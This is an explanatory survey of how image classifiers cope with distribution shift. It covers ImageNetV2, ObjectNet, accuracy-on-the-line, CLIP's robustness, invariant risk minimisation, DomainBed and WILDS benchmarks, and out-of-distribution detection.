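Researchers built new test sets to see how existing image classifiers cope with broader changes than the swapped backgrounds in Waterbirds. Most of this work concerns ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 for testing. For much of the 2010s, accuracy on those 50,000 images was the usual measure of progress in computer vision.

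### A second test set made by the same recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied many of the original images, choosing ones uploaded in about the same period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then selected the images that showed a given object from grids of 48. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten for each class.

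Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. The network in first place came third on the new images, the one in fourth place came first, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, stayed in 64th place.

Chance cannot explain the drop, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is at most about one point. Overfitting by researchers, who had spent years choosing designs that did well on the same test images, does not seem to explain it either. It should have made the newest networks lose the most, but they lost slightly less than the old ones, and each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This comparison would not reveal overfitting that lowered every model's score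 by the same amount. The remaining explanation is a difference between the images themselves.

Recht and colleagues found one in selection frequency, their term for the share of workers who selected an image as an example of its class. They made three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, varying only how they used this share to select images.

| Images chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
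|---|---|---|
| Same mix of frequencies as in ImageNet | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency | 93% | +2.1 points |

The first row is ImageNetV2. The original images had an average frequency of 71% in the same experiment, so the new ones should have been no harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain why the new test images were harder after all. About ten workers judged each image, which gives only a rough estimate of how recognisable it is. Suppose eight out of ten select a photograph. If it comes from ImageNet, whose creators had already thrown out the unclear images, the share of all possible workers who would select it is probably above 80%. If it comes from the unsorted Flickr pool, which contains many poor images, that share is probably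 below 80%. Matching the two sets on the rough estimate therefore fills the new one with less recognisable images, which is selection bias in a test set instead of a training set.

In a simple model of the process, with n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unsorted pool. The constants α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies. If both are 2, as in the paper's illustration, and there are ten workers per image, 29% of the new images would in effect be unsorted.

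Engstrom and colleagues showed each real image to 40 workers. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original test set and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. They estimate that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remain unexplained after correcting for the bias. Most of the drop is therefore not evidence that networks fail on equally clear photographs. But the table shows that accuracy can change by 14 points depending on which correctly labelled photographs from one website are in the test. People seem less sensitive to such choices. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes, and found that average human accuracy was about the same on the old and new images that were hardest for the networks.

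### Photographs taken to order

ImageNetV2 reflects the habits of people who post photographs online. They usually show a chair upright, in a room where one expects a chair, so a network trained on such photographs has seen few chairs lying on a bathroom floor. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) removed the influence of these habits by choosing at random how people should photograph each object.

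Barbu and colleagues hired 5,982 workers to photograph objects at home with their phones. For each picture, the worker was given a randomly chosen room (out of four), viewpoint (out of three) and rotation (out of 50), and had to align the object with a box on the phone's screen. The random choice was meant to prevent networks from identifying the object by its room or angle. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs, covering 313 kinds of household object. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of a screen displaying the object. Most of these were easy for networks to classify, so leaving them out made the test somewhat harder.

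ImageNet includes 113 of the 313 kinds of object. Six well-known networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on the test's pictures of these 113 kinds than on ImageNet. Newer networks did better than older ones on both sets, but the gap stayed large. The objects are mostly in the centre of the picture with little in front of them, so in those respects the test is easier than ImageNet.

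The comparison has weaknesses. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argues that many of the pictures contain several objects, and that Barbu and colleagues should have isolated the intended one before asking a network to name it. Part of the drop may therefore reflect confusion about which object to name. Barbu and colleagues also point out that the random choices do not remove every clue. Some objects are hard to rotate, some usually have the same colour, and workers held certain objects more often than others.

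### A line through the scores

The networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on both new test sets. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for this pattern across many kinds of shift, using more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy out of distribution, and the points often lay almost exactly on a line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models tested on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% among 162 models trained on satellite photographs and tested on pictures from later years.

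Changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of data from the same distribution moved it along the line but not off it. Methods older than deep learning, such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training example, fell on the same line. Theoretical bounds based on the distance between two distributions do not predict this pattern, because they allow a wide band of outcomes around equal accuracy on the two test sets, whereas the real scores formed a narrow line well below equal accuracy.

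Recht and colleagues had already proposed a simple model of how such a line could arise. Every image has a difficulty τ, every network j has a skill s_j, and the chance that the network gets the image right is Φ(s_j − τ), where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy works out as

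accuracy = Φ((s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, gives a quantity that increases linearly with skill. The same is true for a second test set with a different μ and σ, so the stretched accuracies on the two sets form a straight line when plotted against each other.

If the new set is harder but equally varied, every network should lose the same amount on the stretched scale. The best network's fall to 72.2% is a loss of 0.36 on that scale. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the same loss to three other models.

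| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on ImageNet) | 82.9% | 72.2% | (used to set the shift) |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42% |
| Fisher vectors (not a deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23% |

One number gets within about two points of each. Recht and colleagues do not offer the model as the true explanation, but it helps show what the line depends on. The model describes each network's skill with a single number, so all networks must find the same images hard. If only some networks relied on a shortcut, a shift that broke it would hurt only those networks, and the points would scatter away from the line.

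### Shifts that break the pattern

Miller and colleagues found such scatter themselves. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at a new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the pattern. Copies of a network that started from different random seeds show the same kind of scatter on a smaller scale.

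In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report that the relation is reversed on some real datasets, where models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse after the shift. They add that studies may have missed such cases because researchers commonly pick the model with the best ordinary accuracy and never look at the ones that would have done better after the shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report that wrong labels in the training data can be enough to reverse the relation when the inputs also have many features irrelevant to the answer.

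A pooled score can hide a reversal. Suppose, with invented numbers, network A has an ordinary accuracy of 80% and network B 90%, and the new test set contains 770 images of one kind and 230 of another.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 770 images of the first kind | 62% | 60% |
| 230 images of the second kind | 50% | 80% |
| All 1,000 images | 59% | 65% |

One network can look more robust than another across a whole test set yet do worse on most of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such cases with a program that finds the subset of test images on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on data like the training set. They trained 1,800 networks on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 across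 all the test images, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. The networks with better overall scores did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. In wildlife photographs from a new camera, the correlation fell from 0.89 to −0.77 in a subset of up to 1,000 images, which included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. Bobcats outside the subset tended to be in the centre of the picture and photographed in daylight.

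A search for negative correlations may find one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with one group of networks and measuring the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that networks most often got wrong showed hardly any correlation, so difficulty alone does not produce the reversal. The reversed subsets were sometimes small. In a dataset that shifts from photographs and paintings to sketches, the largest clearly reversed subset was 6% of the images. Overall, the results are good evidence that large reversed groups exist in some benchmarks, but a hospital would have to know in advance which patients belong to such groups. The preprint says that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of pooling, while the conference version says only that it "can be".

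*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) measured how closely the ranking of chemistry and biology models on ordinary tests matches their ranking on data unlike their training data. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.44 and 0.77 on molecular tasks, 0.19 when the test consisted of drugs absent from training, and close to zero on two other datasets. Choosing a model by its ordinary score would therefore have worked well on the molecular tasks but no better than chance on the last two datasets.

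### Effective robustness and CLIP

Where the line does hold, it provides a way of telling a robust network from one that is merely accurate. Rohan Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as the height of a model above the line:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − β(ordinary accuracy),

where β is the curve fitted to the ordinary ImageNet models. A model with 75% on ImageNet would be expected to score about 63% on ImageNetV2. If it scores 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

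A bad model can also end up above the line. If the network that scored 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2 guessed at random on half of the images, its scores would drop to about 37.5% and 31.5%. The model in the table above with a similar ImageNet score, 35.1%, got only 24.1% on ImageNetV2, so the guessing would appear to have added about five points of robustness. The measure is therefore only useful for comparing models of similar accuracy.

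For years, no training technique lifted models much above the line on sets such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Then Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which each turn their input into a list of numbers. Training on 400 million captioned images from the web makes the two lists similar when an image and caption belong together and dissimilar otherwise. To classify a photograph, users write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and pick the one whose list is closest to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no training on ImageNet's labels.

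CLIP models reduced the average gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven shifted test sets by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2 they lost about 6 points, while most ImageNet models lost 12. Training CLIP further on a particular task seems to undo part of this gain. Anders Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness declined almost steadily during such training.

### Captions or data

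CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, so it was unclear which one explained its success. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They could rule out the number of images because earlier work had shown that training on more or fewer images from one distribution only moves a model along the line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the replacement test sets.

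To test the effect of training on captions, researchers found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, which already had class labels. They trained one network on this text and another on the labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained network with CLIP's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

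Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the varied images and removing nearly all the language. They used some 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP training was known to give robust models. They first trained a network on the images alone, then trained it to classify using the 11% of photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. Its effective robustness was close to that of CLIP trained on the same photographs with full captions. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

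The remaining possible explanations for CLIP's robustness were the wording of the captions used for classification and the training method, which pulls matching pairs together. Varying the wording in more than a hundred ways gave no more robustness than mixing in random guesses would have. Similar training methods applied to ImageNet's images gave little or none. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images, and that captions help indirectly, by making it easy to assemble such a collection without paying people to label it.

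The experiments show that exchanging one set of images for another changes robustness. They are weaker evidence that diversity causes the change, because the sets differ in many respects and Fang and colleagues did not vary diversity by itself. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) also disputes that captions contribute so little.

CLIP may have done well on these tests simply because it had seen similar images in training. Sketches are out of distribution for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but the web is full of them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, starting with about 200 million web images plus ImageNet. For each picture in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and deleted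 every web image that was more similar than that. This removed 8.3 million images. They then retrained CLIP from scratch.

Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14%. Close matches in the training data therefore accounted for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

Many sketches remained in the training data, though, because the procedure removed a drawing only if it closely resembled one in the test set. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that after a similar deletion for six test sets at once, at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other "renditions" remained. This time they set out to remove all renditions. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or unclear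 cases, trained classifiers to sort the rest, and kept 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. The table compares CLIP trained on these images with CLIP trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also removed images in the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
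| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was less than half as high. The strict sorting had also removed unclear cases, such as collages, but their absence is unlikely to explain the drop. The training set in the second row has no unclear cases either, and the model trained on it does as well as the one trained on the random sample.

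The two studies are consistent if we distinguish between images and *styles* missing from the training data. A network that has seen drawings of cats and photographs of dogs can apparently recognise many drawings of dogs. A network that has seen no drawings does much worse, though still far better than guessing. Training on more photographs reduced the number of renditions a network needed to reach a given accuracy, so some of what it learned from photographs carried over to renditions.

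The 2024 experiment also partly vindicates CLIP. The model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as the one trained on the full mix when both were tested on ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and a set of photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong. Drawings in the training data therefore cannot explain CLIP's success with the oddly placed chairs in ObjectNet. Variety among the photographs might explain it, but neither study tested that directly.

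Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result for renditions to hold for larger models, because the loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. Some models are trained on billions of images, well beyond that range, and outsiders do not know what is in the training data of many of them. A high score on sketches then shows that the model can recognise sketches, but not whether it generalised to them. Barbu and colleagues gave every ObjectNet picture a red border one pixel wide so that people could search for copies in training sets. The border can reveal copies, but not similar photographs taken by other people, such as pictures of chairs on bathroom floors.

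### How many examples a concept needs

Even a very broad dataset has few examples of some things. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects such as goldfish but also activities such as diving. They counted how often each concept appeared in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million images, including an image only if the concept was in both the picture and its caption. They then compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image-generation models.

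Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count,

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples),

so each further gain of b points takes ten times as many examples as the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept with 100 examples has an accuracy of 20% and that b is 10. A concept with 1,000 examples then reaches 30%, and one with a million reaches 60%. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100%, and some of the measured curves dipped slightly for the most common concepts.

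The pattern remained when Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the tests, and when they used models trained entirely on artificial images and captions. But they compared different concepts and did not test the effect of adding examples of a given concept. Some of the apparent effect of frequency could therefore come from other causes, if rare concepts are inherently harder to recognise. A wormsnake, for example, is one of the rarest concepts in the data and is easy to mistake for other snakes. Language models similarly depend on how often a fact appears in their training text.

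If the formula is right, making the whole dataset bigger does little for rare concepts. Doubling it doubles every count and adds about 3 points to every concept in the example, so the 40-point gap between the concept with 100 examples and the one with a million stays the same. Collecting more examples of just the rare concept is much more efficient. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 images and adds 10 points, while the same gain for the common concept would take 9 million.

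Finding those 900 is difficult because more than two thirds of the concepts had almost negligible counts relative to the size of the datasets. A different web collection is unlikely to fill the gaps, because the five datasets differed in size and filtering but tended to lack the same concepts. Among the four used to train the CLIP models, the correlations between concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Captions add to the difficulty, because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the picture and its caption had no concept in common.

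Udandarao and colleagues tested rare concepts directly by collecting "Let It Wag!", a set of 130,000 pictures of 290 of the least frequent concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. They conclude that models of any size underperform on rare concepts. Among the larger models, however, the gap shrank as ImageNet accuracy rose, with each additional point on ImageNet accompanied by about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts.

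## WILDS, DomainBed and the test of proposed remedies

Broader training data made CLIP more robust, but a hospital or a wildlife survey often has to work with the data it has, so many researchers have tried changing the training method instead. Most of their methods also use the source of each training example, such as the hospital, camera or country it came from. Each source is called a domain (or an "environment" in some papers). Researchers hope that a pattern found in every training domain will also hold in a new one, and that shortcuts will vary enough between domains for training to detect and discard them.

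### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known of these methods, usually shortened to IRM. Its example is a network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels in deserts. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% of those in another's, the link between grass and cows varies between the countries, while the shape of a cow does not. Developers normally shuffle all their photographs together before training, which destroys the evidence of this difference.

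A problem with three quantities illustrates the kind of rule the method should find. Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and X₂ an effect of it:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², and X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

If X₁ also has variance σ², the best linear prediction of Y from both is (X₁ + σ²·X₂)/(1 + σ²). The weight on X₂ is then 0.91 in a domain where σ² is 10 and 0.95 in one where it is 20. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both would give X₂ a weight of about 0.94 and leave little weight on X₁. This works until something disturbs X₂, such as a broken sensor that always reports a million. A prediction from X₁ alone is less accurate in the training domains, but the best weight on X₁ is 1 in each of them, and the broken sensor does not affect the prediction.

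IRM treats a network as two parts: Φ, which turns the input into features, and w, a last layer that turns the features into an answer. It looks for features on which the same last layer is the best possible one in every training domain:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best last layer for Φ in each domain e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in domain e. Checking the condition means solving a separate optimisation problem for each domain, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They fixed the last layer as multiplication by w = 1 and minimised

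Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero when scaling all the network's scores slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that domain. If it is not zero, the network is overconfident or underconfident there. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits, labelled 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so the shape of a digit predicted its label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

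| Training method | Accuracy, training domains | Accuracy, test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The penalty works here because the reliability of the colour varies between domains. A rule that uses only the colour and always answers with 85% confidence matches its average accuracy, but it is overconfident in the 80% domain and underconfident in the 90% domain, so the derivatives are about +0.09 and −0.09. A rule that uses only the shape can answer with 75% confidence, which matches its accuracy in both domains, so its derivatives are zero. However, the colour rule has the lower loss, at 0.42 per domain compared with 0.56, so the shape rule has the lower penalised loss only if λ is above about 19. Anyone who chooses λ by accuracy in the training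 domains will choose too small a value.

### Too few domains

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows when IRM can succeed. In its model, each input combines stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, with d unstable features, whose relation to the label changes between domains. The analysis assumes unlimited data from E training domains. If the features combine linearly, IRM finds the best rule based on stable features when E is larger than d, apart from special coincidences. When E is d or smaller, the solution with the lowest loss relies on unstable features.

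Suppose there are two training domains and two unstable features, a picture's greenness and its brightness. In the first domain, greenness points to "cow" with strength 1 and brightness with strength 2. In the second, the strengths are 2 and 1. Each feature's strength varies between the domains, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both, so IRM does not rule it out. In a third domain where both strengths are −1, the sum points to "camel" when the picture shows a cow. The coloured digits avoid this problem because they have two domains and only one unstable feature. Tissue slides from three hospitals probably differ in many more than two respects, so they may not avoid it.

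When the features combine non-linearly, even many domains may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that nearly satisfies the penalised objective but still fails. It uses only stable features close to the training domains and behaves like an ordinarily trained network everywhere else. With 100 unstable features, one version of this network differs from the ideal rule on fewer than four training inputs in a million. In a domain far enough from the training domains, it behaves like an ordinary network on almost every input, and if the unstable features' correlation with the label reverses strongly enough there, nearly all its answers are wrong. The same objection applies to several successors of IRM, including risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in loss between domains. The proof shows that such a network exists but not that training would find it, so it removes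 the guarantee without predicting how often the method fails in practice.

IRM's results in small experiments were also discouraging. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a task with two binary features on which the penalised version of IRM does worse than ordinary training. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports no benefit from IRM on another set of coloured digits, although a network given the same digits in grey classified them well.

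### Nine methods with the same tuning budget

For years, results in this field were hard to compare because each paper used its own datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested nine methods under the same conditions. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. Two contain coloured or rotated handwritten digits. The others include PACS (art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object) and Terra Incognita (animal photographs from different automatic cameras). In each run they hid one domain and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and hidden domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

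| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | (nothing) | 67.0% |
| CORAL | Makes the means and covariances of the features similar across domains | 67.2% |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of images from different domains | 67.1% |
| MLDG | Practises the move to a new domain during training | 66.8% |
| MMD | Reduces another measure of distance between the features of different domains | 66.8% |
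| DANN | Penalises features that reveal the domain to a second network | 66.4% |
| C-DANN | Does the same separately for each class | 66.1% |
| IRM | Looks for features that suit one last layer in all domains | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to the domain with the highest loss | 65.5% |

The largest average improvement over ordinary training was 0.2 points. Results on individual datasets varied more. Mixup gained 1.5 points on one, and group DRO lost 7.5 on another, which explains most of its low average.

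The ordinary networks also beat the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for specialised methods. On PACS, for example, they scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5%. The likely reasons are a larger pretrained network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which here meant training on copies of the images that were randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured. The study did not measure how much each contributed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. Changing the colours at random during training makes colour less useful as a clue, whether or not anyone has identified it as a shortcut.

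*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* does not claim to refute the specialised methods, which might still improve with further work. One could also object that 20 trials search the settings less thoroughly for a method with an extra setting, such as λ, than for ordinary training. But practitioners face the same difficulty, usually with less computing power.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers another explanation for the poor results, which is that adding a penalty can make a network fit the training data worse and so perform worse everywhere. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training loss, and presents its experiments as support for this diagnosis. This approach seems sensible when the right rule fits the training data as well as any other. With the coloured digits, however, a network has to give up some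 training accuracy to ignore the colour.

### Choosing a model without seeing the new domain

Developers normally choose settings by measuring accuracy on held-out data from the distribution they care about. No such data exist when the model must work in an unknown domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing settings, and the results on the coloured digits show how much the method affects accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy when each of the three colour domains in turn was hidden.

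| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain, held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the hidden domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM clearly beat ordinary training only when the researchers used images from the hidden domain to select the network. In the two training domains, colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of the images, so a network that relies on colour scores about 85% on held-out images from those domains, while one that relies on shape scores at most 75%. Selecting by that score therefore favours the network that relies on colour, which will fail in the hidden domain. Holding out a whole training domain for selection leaves only one to train on, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

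Choosing settings with images from the hidden domain raised the average accuracy of ordinary training across all seven datasets from 67.0% to 68.9%. Even then, no method beat it by more than half a point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Any such rule assumes something about how the new domain resembles the old ones, and nobody can test that assumption in advance.

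In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for other warning signs in the training distribution. They compared older and newer pretrained weights for each of 20 network designs. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but the older weights did better on kinds of object absent from training where they spread the images of each class over more dimensions in a way useful for classification. Learning new classes is a different task from recognising the same classes at a new hospital, so this result does not solve the selection problem in DomainBed.

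### Ten shifts from practice

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had doubts about their own datasets, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect labelled cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that users face in practice. The table shows six of them, with results given as percentages of correct answers except for iWildCam, which uses a different score.

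| Dataset and shift | Ordinary, without the shift | Ordinary, with the shift | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tissue from a new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam: animals at new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| RxRx1: cells from new laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| FMoW: later satellite images, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
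| Py150: code from new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Ordinary training did best on four of these six datasets and on all four not shown. CivilComments is the clear exception. The problem there is a rare group of comments, not a missing domain, so the training data contain examples that a method can give more weight to. CORAL and IRM improved on it only because the researchers' implementations also repeated examples from the rare group.

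For WILDS, Koh and colleagues selected only datasets on which ordinary training lost a lot of accuracy, so the benchmark cannot show how common such losses are. Some of the shifts they left out, such as the one from older to newer product reviews, made little difference to accuracy. On records of police stops in New York, they found large differences in accuracy between racial groups. Training specifically on the worst-affected groups did not reduce the differences, possibly because the labels for those groups are noisier.

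A low score in a new domain can also mean that the task is harder there. Ears of wheat, for instance, are harder to detect in fields where they grow close together. Where possible, Koh and colleagues therefore compared a network that had seen some data from the new domain during training with one that had not, testing both on the same images from that domain.

### New hospitals and new cameras

Camelyon17 consists of about 450,000 small patches of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, and a network has to decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. The patches come from only 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supplied the training data, and a fourth supplied the data for choosing settings. Koh and colleagues tested on the fifth because its slides looked the most distinctive. They trained ten networks that differed only in the random seed.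 Average accuracy was 93.2% at the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth and 70.3% at the fifth, where the standard deviation between networks was 6.4 points. That variation makes ten runs too few to tell whether ordinary training or group DRO is better, but CORAL was clearly worse.

The gap of 23 points probably exaggerates the effect of changing hospitals. The 93.2% was measured on other patches of the same 30 slides the networks had trained on, so it does not measure accuracy on new patients even at the training hospitals. Another experiment better indicates how much the missing data mattered. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. None of the three specialised methods improved accuracy here.

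The hospitals differ mostly in how they stain the tissue. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding artificial stain variation to the training images closed the gap on a closely related dataset, but this required someone to know how the hospitals differed. Unlabelled images from the new hospital can help too. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) adapts a trained network to such images, using the network's own predictions as provisional labels. This improved accuracy on Camelyon17 but not on RxRx1 or FMoW, perhaps because their test sets mix images from many domains, so there is no single shift to adapt to.

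iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras around the world. There are 182 possible labels, one of which is "empty". Koh and colleagues trained on photographs from 243 cameras and tested on 48 others. They had assigned the cameras at random, so neither set should be much harder than the other. Their main score, macro F1, is computed for each species from the share of its photographs that the network recognises and the share of the network's identifications that are correct. The average over all species then gives a species with ten photographs the same importance as one with ten thousand.

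Ordinary training achieved a macro F1 of 47.0 on new days at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new cameras, while plain accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the photographs are empty and a few species account for many of the others, so accuracy barely reflects performance on rare animals, which are often the ones ecologists most want to monitor. Part of the drop in macro F1 may arise because the two test sets do not contain exactly the same species. The same few species tend to pass a given camera, always in front of the same background. A network can therefore learn which animals to expect at each camera, which does not help it at a new one.

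IRM did very badly here, scoring 15.1, although it had 243 training domains, far more than most projects have. Koh and colleagues suspect that their way of estimating the penalty is biased for cameras with few photographs. Half the cameras have fewer than 200, and some have only one. Giving every species equal weight in training also did worse than standard training, with a score of 26.2. Cropping each picture with a separate animal detector usually helps, as does combining the predictions for a burst of photographs, but Koh and colleagues left both out to test the training methods by themselves.

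### Declining to answer

If training cannot make a network reliable on unfamiliar inputs, another option is to recognise those inputs, which is called OOD detection, and leave them to a person. The simplest approach uses the network's own confidence. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) uses Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW to study whether that confidence stays accurate after a shift, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are still right about 80% of the time.

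Chou and colleagues list three common measures that need only the network's output. Confidence is the highest probability the network gives to any class. Entropy, −Σ p·log p, measures how evenly it spreads the probability over the classes. Energy, −log Σ exp(s), uses the raw scores s that the network computes before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the raw scores for three classes are 10, 0 and 0 for one image and 2, −8 and −8 for another. Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they are the same for both images, and confidence and entropy cannot distinguish them. Their energies are about −10 and −2. Energy is more informative if unfamiliar images produce weaker scores, as the fading signals that Kang and colleagues observed would suggest. If the scores instead grow as an input moves away from the data, which can happen in ReLU classifiers, all three measures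 will make the input look familiar.

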